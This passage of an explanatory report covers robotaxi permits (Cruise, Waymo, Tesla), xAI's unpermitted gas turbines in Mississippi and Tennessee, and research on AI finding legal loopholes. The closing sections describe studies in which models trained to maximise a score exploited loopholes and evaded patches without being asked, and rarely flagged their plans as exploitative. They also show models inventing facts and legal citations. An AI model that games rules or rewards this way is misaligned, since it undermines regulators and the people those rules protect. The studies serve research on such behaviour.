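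The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, with immediate effect. It accused the company of showing officials a video of the crash that left out the dragging. Cruise said it had played the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to play it in full over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging. In 2024 the company admitted giving federal investigators a false report and paid a $500,000 fine.

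Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped its driverless cars in the rest of the country, including Texas, which had no permit to withdraw. General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business in December 2024. In years of issuing permits, California's regulators had not learned how the cars would behave with a person underneath, but the DMV was able to stop the driverless cars there 22 days after the crash, and it might have acted sooner if Cruise had told it everything.

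Officials can also withdraw part of a permission, as California did with Waymo. In May 2026 Waymo's cars drove into construction zones on freeways. The company stopped freeway rides, recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles, and resumed the rides in July. On 5 November, as Popa reports in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (2026), three cars entered a closed construction area near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the DMV changed Waymo's permit to bar it from freeways until it shows that its cars can handle such situations.

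Nobody was hurt on either day, and Waymo still provides more than half a million passenger trips a week on ordinary streets. It has also paused freeway rides in every other market, so one state's permit again protected people in states with weaker rules. Still, the November failures resembled those in May. The DMV responded within a week, but its response to the earlier incidents had not solved the problem.

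### Driver assistance and chartered cars

Tesla has relied on the distinction between assisting a driver and replacing one, with more success than Uber had in 2016. At automation Levels 0 to 2, a system assists a human driver, who must watch the road and remains responsible. At Levels 3 to 5, the system does all the driving, at least under some conditions. California requires autonomous-vehicle permits only for Levels 3 to 5. Tesla classifies its Full Self-Driving software as Level 2, so customers may use it without one. The company has held a permit to test autonomous cars with a driver, but it reported no autonomous test miles in California from 2020 to 2024, while hundreds of thousands of its customers were using the software.

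A car's automation level depends on what its designers intend the human to do. Uber's prototypes needed a human to watch them, but its argument failed because it was building a car that would eventually need no driver. The NTSB judged that Uber was aiming for Level 4. Tesla tells drivers to supervise its software at all times. Its advertising was less clear, and in December 2025 the DMV adopted a judge's finding that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" had misled customers. By then, Tesla had added the word "Supervised".

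Carrying passengers requires a separate permission. In March 2025 the CPUC gave Tesla a charter-party carrier permit, which covers trips in cars with human drivers and is the kind that UberCab's limousine drivers had used in 2010. That July Tesla opened a service in the San Francisco Bay Area in which an employee sat behind the wheel and supervised the software. Customers could summon the car with Tesla's robotaxi app, but legally they were hiring a car with a human driver who used driver-assistance software.

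This was avoidance rather than avoision, because Tesla kept the human driver that the category requires. Tesla still couldn't offer driverless rides in California without approval. But the legal distinction doesn't match the danger very closely. A Tesla employee who watches software drive all day can become as complacent as Uber's operator did, and the state collects much less information about assisted cars than about autonomous ones.

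Courts and federal investigators deal with many of the resulting harms. In August 2025 a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million over a 2019 crash in which a car on Autopilot killed a young woman. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes later deaths in federal records so heavily redacted that the public can learn little from them. Motorhead (2026), a critic of the company, argues in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that crashes involving the assistance software have risen faster than the miles driven. Part of the rise may come from a shift towards city streets, where driving is harder, so the figures do not show that the software got worse.

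### Texas before and after its authorisation law

Unlike California, Texas let Tesla run driverless cars on public roads without a permit. A 2017 Texas law required that the cars be able to obey traffic laws and have insurance and a recording device, and it stopped cities from adding their own rules. Tesla began selling rides in Austin on 22 June 2025. Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025) reported about a dozen cars, each with an observer in the front passenger seat instead of a driver behind the wheel.

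Two days earlier, Governor Greg Abbott had signed a law requiring companies to get authorisation for commercial driverless service. Several Austin legislators asked Tesla to wait for the law. Tesla did not, and because the requirement only took effect on 28 May 2026, the company could operate for 11 months without authorisation.

The new Texas approval requires much less than California's. A company states that its cars can obey traffic laws, meet federal safety standards and stop safely if the system fails, and it gives emergency services instructions for dealing with the cars. It does not need separate permits for testing and for public service. The more important change may be that the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles can now suspend or restrict a company whose cars endanger the public, which nobody in Texas could do to Cruise in 2023.

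The law also created a public register. *Waymo dominira registracijama vozila* (2026), a Serbian news item, reports that Waymo had 577 vehicles on the register in June, the most of any company. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reports that Tesla had registered 1,107 of its new Cybercabs by late November but riders had spotted only 518, so registration is a poor guide to how many are in service.

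On 3 September, Tesla put dozens of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, on Austin's streets. By the next day, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, had opened an investigation. Techdirt's *Musk’s Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (2026) says the investigation concerns federal safety standards. Tesla could avoid California's permits by starting in Texas, but the federal standards control market access in every state.

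### Where Tesla and Waymo stand

Waymo took the slower route through California. It received the state's first permit to test without a driver in October 2018 but was not allowed to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco until August 2023, almost five years later. It still leads Tesla by a wide margin nationally, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026), which compared the companies' driverless miles after Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, declared that the race in Austin had never been a real contest. *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (Nevada Department of Business and Industry, 2026) announced in August 2026 that both companies could offer paid driverless rides in the county that includes Las Vegas.

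| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles a week, whole country | 3.9 million (average, April to June) | 558,000 (best week) |
| Driverless miles a week, Austin | 406,000 (average, April to June) | 438,000 (week ending 18 October) |
| Vehicles allowed in Nevada in the first year | 1,000 | 5,000 |

The Austin figures compare Tesla's best week with Waymo's average several months earlier, so Waymo may still have been ahead there in October. But Tesla's mileage in the city had grown 30% in a week, and Nevada's decision lets the company expand faster than Waymo.

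Their safety records are harder to compare. Waymo's researchers published a study in 2025 of 56.7 million driverless miles and found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had in the same cities. Although the analysis is Waymo's own, it used crash reports that the company must file with the government, and the difference is too large to dismiss easily. Tesla has driven far fewer miles without anyone supervising. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes eight crashes in the Cybercab's first two months. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that four of them happened during driverless service, at about 5 mph or less, and that the two with reported injuries happened during tests with a driver. Nobody can calculate a crash rate from these without the Cybercab's own mileage.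 In October NHTSA (2026) also began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. It had four reports of this, none involving a crash, and had not decided whether to investigate further.

Slow permits did not stop Waymo from becoming the leader in self-driving cars. Two of its three largest markets, the Bay Area and Los Angeles, are in California, and each produces more driverless miles than Tesla's whole network. But Waymo's lead doesn't prove that permits help a company. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009, had an unusually patient owner, and also used Arizona's permissive rules to open its first driverless service to the public in 2020. Cruise obtained California's permits and failed. Uber avoided them at first, sold its self-driving unit in 2020, and now relies on partners. *Houston, We Have a Robotaxi* (Gil, 2026) describes Uber's plan to offer other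 companies' driverless technology in the Bay Area and then Houston.

### Delays avoided and approvals kept

Uber saved about three days by refusing to apply in California. Tesla may have saved years by starting in Austin, but no more than the five Waymo took, since Waymo spent much of that time improving its cars. One person died in Uber's Arizona tests, though the permit Uber avoided would probably not have saved her. Tesla's early start has brought little gain so far, because Waymo was already selling driverless rides in Austin. But if Waymo's safety results hold as its service grows, slow approvals will also lead to more deaths by keeping human drivers on the road longer.

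California stopped Uber within a week. Arizona suspended the company 15 months after its cars arrived, but at the end of 2019 the state still required no approval for tests with a person in the car. Texas began requiring authorisation in May 2026, about three and a half years after Cruise's first driverless rides in Austin in late 2022. California kept its approval requirement, and Texas, which had offered companies a way around it, adopted a lighter version.

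## Gas turbines for xAI's data centres in Memphis and Southaven

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, treated the gas turbines powering its data centres as mobile equipment, much as Uber argued in California that its self-driving cars were not autonomous. xAI had more success than Uber at first, because officials in Tennessee and Mississippi accepted that the turbines were mobile. By the end of July 2026, xAI had 69 turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, and no air permit for any of them.

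### What an air permit examines

A gas turbine burns natural gas to turn a generator. Its exhaust contains fine particles, nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog, and formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. The federal Clean Air Act requires a company to get a permit before it starts building a major source of such pollution. In Southaven, a plant like xAI's counts as major if it could emit 250 tons of a regulated pollutant a year when running constantly at full capacity.

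The *Complaint* (2026) that the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, filed against xAI describes what the review involves. The company must model how its pollution will spread and show that it will not raise concentrations above federal limits. Officials determine the best available pollution controls, taking cost into account, and set an emission limit based on them. The public can comment before they decide. For gas turbines the best control is often selective catalytic reduction, which can remove 90% or more of the nitrogen oxides in the exhaust by injecting ammonia so that a catalyst can turn them into nitrogen and water.

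Federal law gives officials a year to decide on a permit once the application is complete, and preparing an application can take months. xAI received each of its two permits in roughly six months.

### From Memphis to Southaven

xAI leased a disused factory in Memphis in March 2024 and wanted to train AI models there within months. The local grid could not supply enough power that quickly, so the company brought in turbines on trailers. The Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits in Memphis, took the view that it had no authority over mobile turbines that stayed in one place for less than 364 days.

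Because the turbines had no permit, officials also knew less about what was running. In spring 2025 the mayor of Memphis, Paul Young, said that only 15 of the 35 turbines were on. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a non-profit law group, then published thermal images showing 33 giving off heat. On 2 July the county granted a permit for 15 turbines, about 11 months after xAI began running them without one.

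That month an xAI subsidiary, MZX Tech, bought land in Southaven, across the state line and about a mile from the company's second Memphis data centre. On 25 July an xAI executive, Brent Mayo, told Mississippi's environmental regulator that the company planned to run turbines there. Four days later the regulator replied in a two-paragraph letter that the turbines needed no permit if each stayed on its trailer and left within 12 months. The first three arrived on 1 August. Crossing the state line gave xAI a new regulator, but Shelby County had read the rules in much the same way, so treating the turbines as mobile and temporary mattered more than moving to Mississippi. According to the NAACP, Mayo had told a public meeting that xAI would be "copying and pasting" what it did in Memphis.

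| Place and date | On site without a permit | Permitted | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memphis, August 2024 | 16 | 0 | About 105 MW |
| Memphis, 31 March 2025 | 35 | 0 | 421 MW |
| Memphis, 2 July 2025 | – | 15 | 247 MW permitted |
| Southaven, 31 October 2025 | 18 | 0 | 401 MW |
| Southaven, 3 January 2026 | 27 | 0 | At least 495 MW |
| Southaven, 11 March 2026 | 27 | 41 | 1,200 MW permitted |
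| Southaven, 14 April 2026 | 33 | 41 | – |
| Southaven, May 2026 | 46 | 41 | – |
| Southaven, June 2026 | 57 | 41 | – |
| Southaven, 30 July 2026 | 69 | 41 | – |

The counts of unpermitted turbines up to April 2026 come from the NAACP's court filings, which rely on aerial photographs and emails from xAI's consultant. The June count comes from Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026), and the May and July counts come from Rozier's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (2026). The 495 MW figure is based on a lower assumed output per turbine than the 401 MW figure, so the plant's capacity grew by more than the difference between them.

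The 41 permitted turbines are separate from the temporary ones, and xAI plans to install them as a permanent power plant. MZX Tech applied for the permit on 22 August 2025 and received it on 11 March 2026. Meanwhile, the number of temporary turbines kept growing. The regulator's exemption had set no limit on that number, and in May the regulator said that xAI did not have to report new arrivals.

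### Two readings of "mobile"

Mississippi's rules exempt "mobile sources" from permits but do not define the term. The regulator reasoned that a turbine on a flatbed trailer is mobile, and that one leaving within a year is temporary. Federal law offers some support by treating portable engines, such as a generator on a building site, as "nonroad engines", which count as mobile sources unless they stay in one place for more than 12 months. Hardiman reports in *SpaceX says Mississippi regulators approved turbines* that when xAI asked the court to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit, its lawyers argued that the state had approved the turbines and that its rules allowed them. SpaceX had bought xAI earlier in the year.

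The Southern Environmental Law Center and Earthjustice, another non-profit law group, represent the NAACP. They answer in the NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), starting from the definition used by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), under which a mobile source is a motor vehicle, a nonroad vehicle or a nonroad engine. The turbines cannot drive and do not carry anything, so they could only be nonroad engines. But an engine is not a nonroad engine if it falls under the federal emission standards for new stationary sources, and those standards cover gas turbines of this size. They also specify that a stationary turbine may be "mounted on a vehicle for portability".

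The NAACP argues that the 12-month limit is irrelevant because Mississippi has no exemption for temporary plants. The state instead offers a special permit for plants that move from site to site.

The NAACP has the stronger argument. The federal standards classed turbines as stationary even when they were on trailers. The size and installation of xAI's turbines do not support its case either. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, notes that the turbines weigh more than 200,000 pounds each and are about 100 feet long. xAI set them on concrete pads and connected them to gas pipes and transformers.

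Still, Uber ignored orders to stop, whereas xAI asked the regulator first and got a written answer. That is a good reason for a court to reduce a penalty, but it does not change what the law requires, and it became a weaker excuse as time passed. On 30 July 2026 the regulator allowed 13 turbines to stay beyond the 12-month limit it had set as a condition of the exemption, three of them by up to five months.

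### Estimates and measurements of pollution

An engineer working for the NAACP calculated that the 27 turbines on site in January 2026 could emit 1,733 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and the 33 on site in April 2,508 tons. The permit for the permanent plant allows 423 tons. Dividing by capacity gives the fairest comparison:

- temporary plant: 1,733 tons ÷ 495 MW = 3.5 tons per MW
- permanent plant: 423 tons ÷ 1,200 MW = 0.35 tons per MW

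The temporary plant could therefore pollute ten times as much per megawatt. The Memphis permit, which allows 87 tons from 247 MW, also allows 0.35 tons per MW. Most of the difference comes from catalytic controls. xAI fitted them to the 14 smallest turbines in Southaven, although it was not required to, but the larger ones had only water injection, which cools the flame and reduces pollution less.

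These are maximum figures, and actual emissions were probably lower. A thermal camera showed at least nine of the 18 turbines running on one day in October 2025. The NAACP also calls the plant by far the largest industrial source of nitrogen oxides in the Memphis area, but it compares the plant's potential emissions with the 743 tons that the next largest source actually emitted. The 27 turbines would have had to emit at least 43% of their maximum to exceed that. This seems likely for a plant powering a data centre day and night, but the NAACP's figures do not prove it.

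In June 2025 the city of Memphis had a laboratory sample the air at three places on two days, and reported no dangerous levels of the pollutants it tested for. The Southern Environmental Law Center objected that the tests left out ozone, the main component of smog. Using satellite data, researchers at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, found that peak levels of nitrogen dioxide near the data centre had risen by 79% since xAI arrived. Both results could be right, because two days of sampling can miss a peak, and a peak can rise sharply without becoming dangerous. Neither result shows how much of the pollution came from the turbines rather than from the nearby refinery, steel mill and gas power plant.

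Monitors in Memphis and in DeSoto County, which includes Southaven, already showed ozone above the federal limit. No one knows how much illness the turbines have caused. The NAACP's members describe losing sleep, staying indoors and fearing for relatives with asthma or heart disease, but not illnesses that a doctor has traced to the plant.

### The courts and the EPA in 2026

The NAACP sued xAI and MZX Tech on 14 April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, which lets citizens sue when the government does not. In May it asked for an order to stop the turbines while the case continued. On 15 June the federal government asked the court to end the lawsuit. The Department of Justice's *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) argues that only the executive branch may decide whether to enforce federal law, and that cutting power to xAI's chatbot, Grok, would harm national security.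 A Pentagon official said that Grok had helped American forces strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Kanu and Wittenberg's *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (2026) reports that Mississippi also opposed the lawsuit and that the EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, joined the government's request in July.

Judge Debra Brown ruled on 19 October that the government could join the case but could not end it over the NAACP's objection. On 30 October she rejected xAI's own request to dismiss the case. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that she found the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its view, that the court did not have to share that view, and that the turbines were not mobile sources. She has rejected xAI's main defence but has not yet decided whether the company broke the law.

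The EPA's January 2026 rule still counted portable turbines as stationary. According to the EPA's *New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), the rule created a class of temporary turbines that may stay for up to 24 months, must meet an emission limit and need less monitoring. A company may not extend the 24 months by swapping one temporary turbine for another. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* describes the rule as a ruling that such turbines need permits. This slightly overstates the rule, which concerns emission standards, but the need for a permit follows from classifying the turbines as stationary.

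The same rule exempts portable turbines that qualify as nonroad engines, but Trinity Consultants' *EPA Finalizes NSPS KKKKa* explains that nobody can use this exemption until the EPA writes nonroad standards for them. Trinity is the firm that corresponded with Mississippi for xAI. In September the EPA was considering a rule that could treat some temporary turbines as mobile, according to an environmental lawyer cited in Harder's *Trump moves to ease environmental rules for data centers* (2026). The law firm Clark Hill says this classification would free them from the review that major new sources must undergo. The EPA had already proposed in May to let developers do more construction before they have a permit.

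Such a rule would remove the main check on turbines like xAI's. In its January rule (Federal Register, 2026), the EPA decided not to require catalytic controls nationally on small and medium turbines, because it found them too expensive for the pollution they prevent. Some companies had argued that officials should instead decide site by site, when they review a permit. If temporary turbines no longer need that review, no official will decide whether they should have catalytic controls.

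### Data centres in Texas

Environmental groups accuse developers in Texas of using a different regulatory category to avoid stricter rules. Harder reports that the groups threatened in July to sue VoltaGrid and Vantage, which are building data-centre projects there, for using permits meant for minor sources of pollution. These permits require weaker controls and less public review. VoltaGrid's permit allows 49.97 tons of nitrogen oxides a year in an area where a source counts as major at 50 tons. The groups allege that companies divide or limit their projects to stay below the threshold.

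Staying below an emissions threshold is lawful if the plant really emits that little. In that case the rule has worked, because the company has cut its pollution to avoid the stricter review. If the company has split one large plant into several small ones on paper, the public gets neither the lower emissions nor the review. In both cases, these developers hold permits with a limit that officials can check, while xAI's temporary turbines have no such permit.

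### What a late permit can correct

The delay in approving thalidomide gave doctors abroad time to discover an unknown danger. The harm from nitrogen oxides was already known. In the earlier condition, this means that D, the time needed to discover the harm, was close to zero, and correction depended on R, the time needed to respond. An air permit shortens R by making the company install controls before it starts. Without one, the response in Southaven will take almost two years, from the first turbines in August 2025 to the July 2027 deadline for shutting down the last.

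The tenfold difference in emissions suggests that the permits xAI obtained later improved its permanent plants. But those permits covered different machines, so no official ever reviewed the turbines that were already running. The permits also could not undo people's earlier exposure to pollution.

Running temporary turbines before the permanent plant had a permit also weakened the officials' position. Before construction, a delay costs the company money, which gives it a reason to offer better pollution controls. But when Mississippi held its public hearing on the permanent plant in February 2026, 27 temporary turbines were already on site. Refusing or delaying the permit would have kept these dirtier turbines running longer. Emails obtained by the NAACP mention a "rush to get this permit finalized". By June the Pentagon was also treating the power supply as a military need.

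A court can still order xAI to pay penalties, because under Mississippi's rules a later permit does not excuse a company for building without one. The maximum is $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $57 million per violation from 1 August 2025 to the ruling of 30 October 2026. The money would go to the US Treasury rather than to the neighbours, and it is small compared with the billions of dollars that a large data centre costs. An order to install pollution controls or shut down the turbines would help the people nearby more.

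### A head start of seven to eleven months

xAI ran turbines for about 11 months in Memphis and seven in Southaven before it had a permit at either site. In Southaven the permit then stopped being the obstacle, because late deliveries held up the permanent turbines. xAI gained computing power sooner, and the government says the military benefited. In return, people nearby were exposed to pollution that catalytic controls could have cut by about nine-tenths.

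The catch-up time was 26 months, measured from August 2024, when turbines were on site in Memphis, to the ruling that the Southaven turbines were not mobile. xAI could still appeal, and the EPA could make the exemption lawful. The approval requirement has survived so far, and both permanent plants have permits, but in July 2026 Southaven still had 69 turbines without a permit.

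## AI systems that search for legal loopholes

xAI's argument that its turbines were mobile illustrates what a search for a loophole requires. The company had the text of a rule, Mississippi's exemption for mobile sources, and a goal, which was to get power within months. It had a plan, to leave the turbines on their trailers, and it needed a test of whether the plan would work. It tested the plan by asking the state regulator, which accepted it within four days. A federal judge rejected it 15 months later. A plan can thus pass an easy test and fail a harder one, and a company can profit in between.

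Lawyers and accountants usually search for legal loopholes, and their fees limit long searches to clients with a lot at stake. Researchers have begun to use AI for parts of this work, mostly in tax law, because its rules are detailed and the value of a successful plan can be measured in dollars. Tax rules, like bank capital rules, rarely require anyone to wait for approval, so this research measures how well AI finds gaps in a legal text, not how much waiting time it saves.

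### Evolving tax schemes against audits

Researchers at MIT and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, began this work before modern language models existed. They published early papers in 2014 and 2015. *Detecting tax evasion* (Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues, 2016) described the full program, STEALTH, which evolves tax schemes and audit rules against each other. The researchers wanted to anticipate new schemes because promoters tend to respond to each crackdown with a variant of the old scheme. For instance, after American officials disallowed a tax shelter called BOSS, promoters sold a variant called Son of BOSS, which the new audit checks did not detect.

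In STEALTH, a scheme is a sequence of transactions between taxpayers and partnerships. The program starts with random sequences, keeps those that score well, and combines and alters them to produce the next generation. The researchers had written some of the tax law on partnerships as computer code, so the program could calculate the tax after every transaction. The auditors evolve in the same way. Each audit sheet assigns points to suspicious kinds of transaction, and the points on a sheet must add up to 1, because a tax agency cannot watch everything closely. A scheme's audit score, which represents its risk of an audit, is the total of the points its transactions attract. Its overall score is

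deductible loss × (1 − audit score)

and an audit sheet does well when schemes do badly. Suppose that one scheme creates a deductible loss of $100,000 with an audit score of 0.25, and another creates a loss of $80,000 with an audit score of zero. The first scores 75,000 and the second 80,000, so the safer scheme spreads. Audit sheets that assign points to its transactions then gain an advantage.

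The researchers tested the program on iBOB, a known scheme that raises the recorded cost of an asset so that its owner appears to make no profit on selling it. Each transaction seems to comply with the law, but together they have no purpose except to avoid tax, which makes the scheme a good example of avoision. The researchers ran each version of the test 100 times. When the audit sheets had no way to detect iBOB, it evolved in 34% of the runs. When the sheets could detect iBOB, it did not spread. In a third version, every audit sheet had to leave out one kind of transaction. Schemes quickly shifted to whichever kind most sheets left out, the sheets adapted more slowly to cover it, and the cycle repeated.

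Hemberg and colleagues think this resembles real audits, but they designed the third version to produce cycles, so it is weak evidence that cycles occur in practice. They also gave the program the kinds of assets and companies that iBOB needs, and acknowledge that it could not find good schemes without such help. They worked out two variants with extra layers of partnerships, and the program found only the one that would avoid the tax. The program generated and tested plans, but people translated the law and supplied most of the components.

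A later MIT thesis gave both roles to language models. In Bhattacharya's *Discovering and Detecting Tax Avoidance Using Natural Language Processing and Coevolutionary Algorithms* (2025), one model plans transactions that reduce tax without attracting suspicion, and another writes patterns for detecting them. The planner consistently found iBOB, as well as variants that were more effective than the known ones. The auditor's patterns became more specific in response, and again neither side gained a lasting advantage. Bhattacharya has continued the work with two of STEALTH's creators in *A Hybrid LLM-Coevolution Framework to Generate Abusive Tax Strategies* (2026). Because the thesis began with a scheme that officials had already described in public, it is stronger evidence that language models can improve known schemes than that they can find unknown ones.

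### Tax plans from the text of the law

Translating law into code is slow, and a language model can read the law directly. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, tested this approach on Shelter Check, a collection of 36 known American strategies for reducing tax. Most come from the Internal Revenue Service's public list of transactions it considers abusive. The list omits details a taxpayer would need, so an expert in tax law had to reconstruct each strategy step by step, which took at least nine hours. Many of these experts charge over $1,000 an hour. In 21 of the strategies, the taxpayer escapes tax through the wording of the law, rather than by postponing the tax or shifting income to somebody who pays less.

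The researchers asked four models to judge, by two standards, whether each strategy would achieve its goals. A "viable" strategy has a reasonable legal basis, so a taxpayer who discloses it may avoid penalties. A "correct" strategy works under the law. Many real tax shelters are viable but not correct, and their users hope not to be audited. The researchers then changed one step in each strategy so that it would definitely fail, and asked again. An expert would have rejected all 36 altered strategies by either standard.

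| Model | Original strategies judged viable | Altered strategies judged viable | Altered strategies judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 35 of 36 | 12 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Claude 4 | 35 of 36 | 20 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 34 of 36 | 14 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Llama 3.3 | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 | 11 of 36 |

The zeros in the last column make the models look better than they are, because the researchers kept rewriting the altered steps until the three stronger models rejected every strategy as incorrect. Before the rewrites, the models had made up facts that would let the altered strategies succeed. Claude 4 still judged more than half of the rewritten strategies viable, and a model that agrees so readily is poor at screening its own ideas.

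The models also struggled to produce plans of their own. When the researchers removed a step from a strategy, the best models filled it in correctly about half the time. The researchers also asked two earlier models to write whole strategies, which an expert graded. OpenAI's o1-preview got full marks for 11 of its 36 strategies and Claude 3.5 for 7. A strategy could get full marks without matching the known one if it met the goals and made commercial sense. However, each prompt contained the relevant extracts from the law, which an expert had selected from hundreds of thousands of pages, so the models did not have to work out where to look, which is a large part of finding a loophole.

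One of o1-preview's strategies appears to be new. The researchers searched court decisions, tax agency documents and other material and found nothing like it. In an article for tax professionals, *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2025), they judge that the strategy would probably lose in court and that a taxpayer would probably have to report it to the tax agency. They see little danger to government revenue from it but regard it as a warning about what AI may do next.

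### The cost of checking

These results suggest where the remaining cost lies. If a candidate plan costs g to produce and c to check, and a share p of the candidates work, then a working plan costs on average

(g + c) / p

For o1-preview, p was 11/36, or about 0.31. Suppose that the model writes plans for almost nothing and that a lawyer charging $1,000 an hour needs three hours to check each one. A working plan then costs about $9,800. At the same rate, the Shelter Check expert's nine hours would have cost at least $9,000. Inventing a new strategy by hand would presumably take longer than reconstructing an old one, so AI may still save money, but generating plans cheaply is not enough to make loopholes cheap to find. If a model could check a plan reliably for $1, a working plan would cost a little over $3.

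In 2025 models could not do this. When Blair-Stanek and colleagues had the four models grade the new strategies, the three stronger models' grades had correlations of 0.30 to 0.48 with the expert's, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Claude 4 graded half of the strategies higher than the expert did.

Newer models are generally much more capable, but they have improved unevenly at citing legal sources. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), the rate at which ChatGPT models invented legal citations did not consistently fall over eight generations, and GPT-5.1 invented them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. A careful user can look up a citation in minutes, so this is less serious than a mistake in the legal reasoning. But many users do not check. In *AI is creating a new class of tax liability*, an opinion piece for accountants, Farris (2026) describes a profession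 busy correcting false AI tax advice before it leads to audits. A client who claims a nonexistent deduction may break the law without meaning to. By making searches easier, AI may therefore produce more mistakes as well as more avoidance.

### Training that rewards loopholes

People asked the models in Shelter Check to reduce taxes. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (June 2026), Liu, Mou and colleagues tested whether a model would find loopholes without being told to look for them. They used reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score.

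Their test, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated rule systems. The researchers made 32 of them from real rules, on subjects such as insider trading, bankruptcy and airline tickets, by removing later changes that had closed known loopholes. They invented another 20 with planted loopholes, then made the last 20 by rewriting each of those as a story about a fictional world.

Alibaba's open model Qwen3 reads the rules and the scoring system and writes a plan. A second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, translates the plan into actions, works out their consequences under fixed rules and calculates a score. When a plan exploits a loophole, the researchers' program adds a new rule, called a patch, to close it. Later plans that break the patch earn nothing. At the end, Gemini compares the loopholes Qwen3 exploited with the changes the researchers had removed.

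Training helped on the historical rules. The trained model rediscovered 61.25% of the loopholes. Without this training, the same model found 53.75% if it simply wrote equally many plans. On the invented rules, the trained model was not in the lead:

| Method | Historical | Invented, realistic setting | Invented, fictional setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
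| Repeatedly combining and altering plans | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

So most of the ability was already in the model before this training. Some of it may have been memory, since the model may have read news reports and policy documents describing the historical loopholes. The results on the invented rules are consistent with this, but Liu and colleagues attribute them to each invented system having one main planted loophole, so that a search soon runs out of things to find, whereas real rules have many. They also found that a model trained only on historical rules scored more than 15 percentage points higher on invented rules than one trained on the invented rules directly. That suggests a general skill, although the comparison uses the best of several saved versions of the model, which probably exaggerates the difference.

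A search of German law provides some evidence that language models can find new loopholes, not just recall known ones. The security expert Bruce Schneier quotes its findings in *AIs Hacking the Law* (2026). Researchers used language models to identify what they call a substantial number of vulnerabilities, none of them previously recorded as far as they know. They have published only those they think could be exploited without serious harm. They also point out that courts stop most exploits by interpreting the law against them, so a newly found loophole is not always usable.

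One of the SocioHack systems directly involves approval delays. American drug law once let the maker of a branded drug profit by delaying a generic competitor's approval by 30 months, and then doing so again. In 2003, Congress limited this to one delay per generic application. The trained model rediscovered this loophole first, then one that the Supreme Court restricted in 2013, and then others that Congress has considered closing but has not.

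### What patches and safeguards did

The model kept finding loopholes after earlier ones were patched. When the researchers extended the training from 10 rounds to 100 on five historical systems, it found between 12 and 65 loopholes in each. Many patches banned a visible feature of a plan but left its mechanism alone, so later plans could satisfy the new wording and achieve much the same thing. When the researchers multiplied the penalties for bad outcomes by 20, the model made its first discovery later but still found most of the historical loopholes.

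Even so, the patches made loopholes harder to use. In most of the five systems the highest score came early, and in four of them no plan in the last round passed the check against all the patches. A regulator that kept closing gaps at this rate might never close them all, but it could leave companies with few worth exploiting.

The models' own safeguards were weaker. Models often refused direct requests for loopholes, but almost never refused requests to maximise a score. When the trained model reviewed its own plans, it recognised only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative. If a company trained an AI agent to bring products to market as early as possible, the agent might learn to route them through an exempt category without anyone at the company asking for a loophole or noticing its use.

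The simulation provides little evidence about how well these plans would work outside it, because nobody tried them on a real institution. The AI judge was fairly reliable at comparing plans with known loopholes, agreeing with human reviewers on 93 of 100 comparisons. On a scale from 1 to 4, it rated the feasibility of the trained model's plans at a modest 2.8 for the historical rules and 1.9 for the fictional ones. Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence of a mechanism, not as an estimate of real damage.

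The tests also covered only openly available models, and the best commercial ones might do better. But a model with 4 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop, found 52% of the historical loopholes after the same training. Restricting access to the largest models would therefore not prevent this kind of search.

### Using what the search finds

None of the researchers carried out a plan or described a company that used AI to avoid an approval. In most of the earlier cases, using the route was harder than finding it. A bank that wanted a conduit needed enough credit to guarantee the conduit's debts, a drug company that wants to test in Australia needs a clinic there, and xAI needed land, gas and dozens of turbines. Such companies could already afford good lawyers, so cheaper searches save them relatively little.

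Small businesses and households may gain more, because they could rarely pay for a search before. That would be fairer in one respect, since rich taxpayers would lose an advantage, but it could also increase the harm. As with Merrell's tablets, the damage depends on how many people a workaround reaches. A loophole that may be tolerable when a hundred companies use it could defeat the rule if a million people did.

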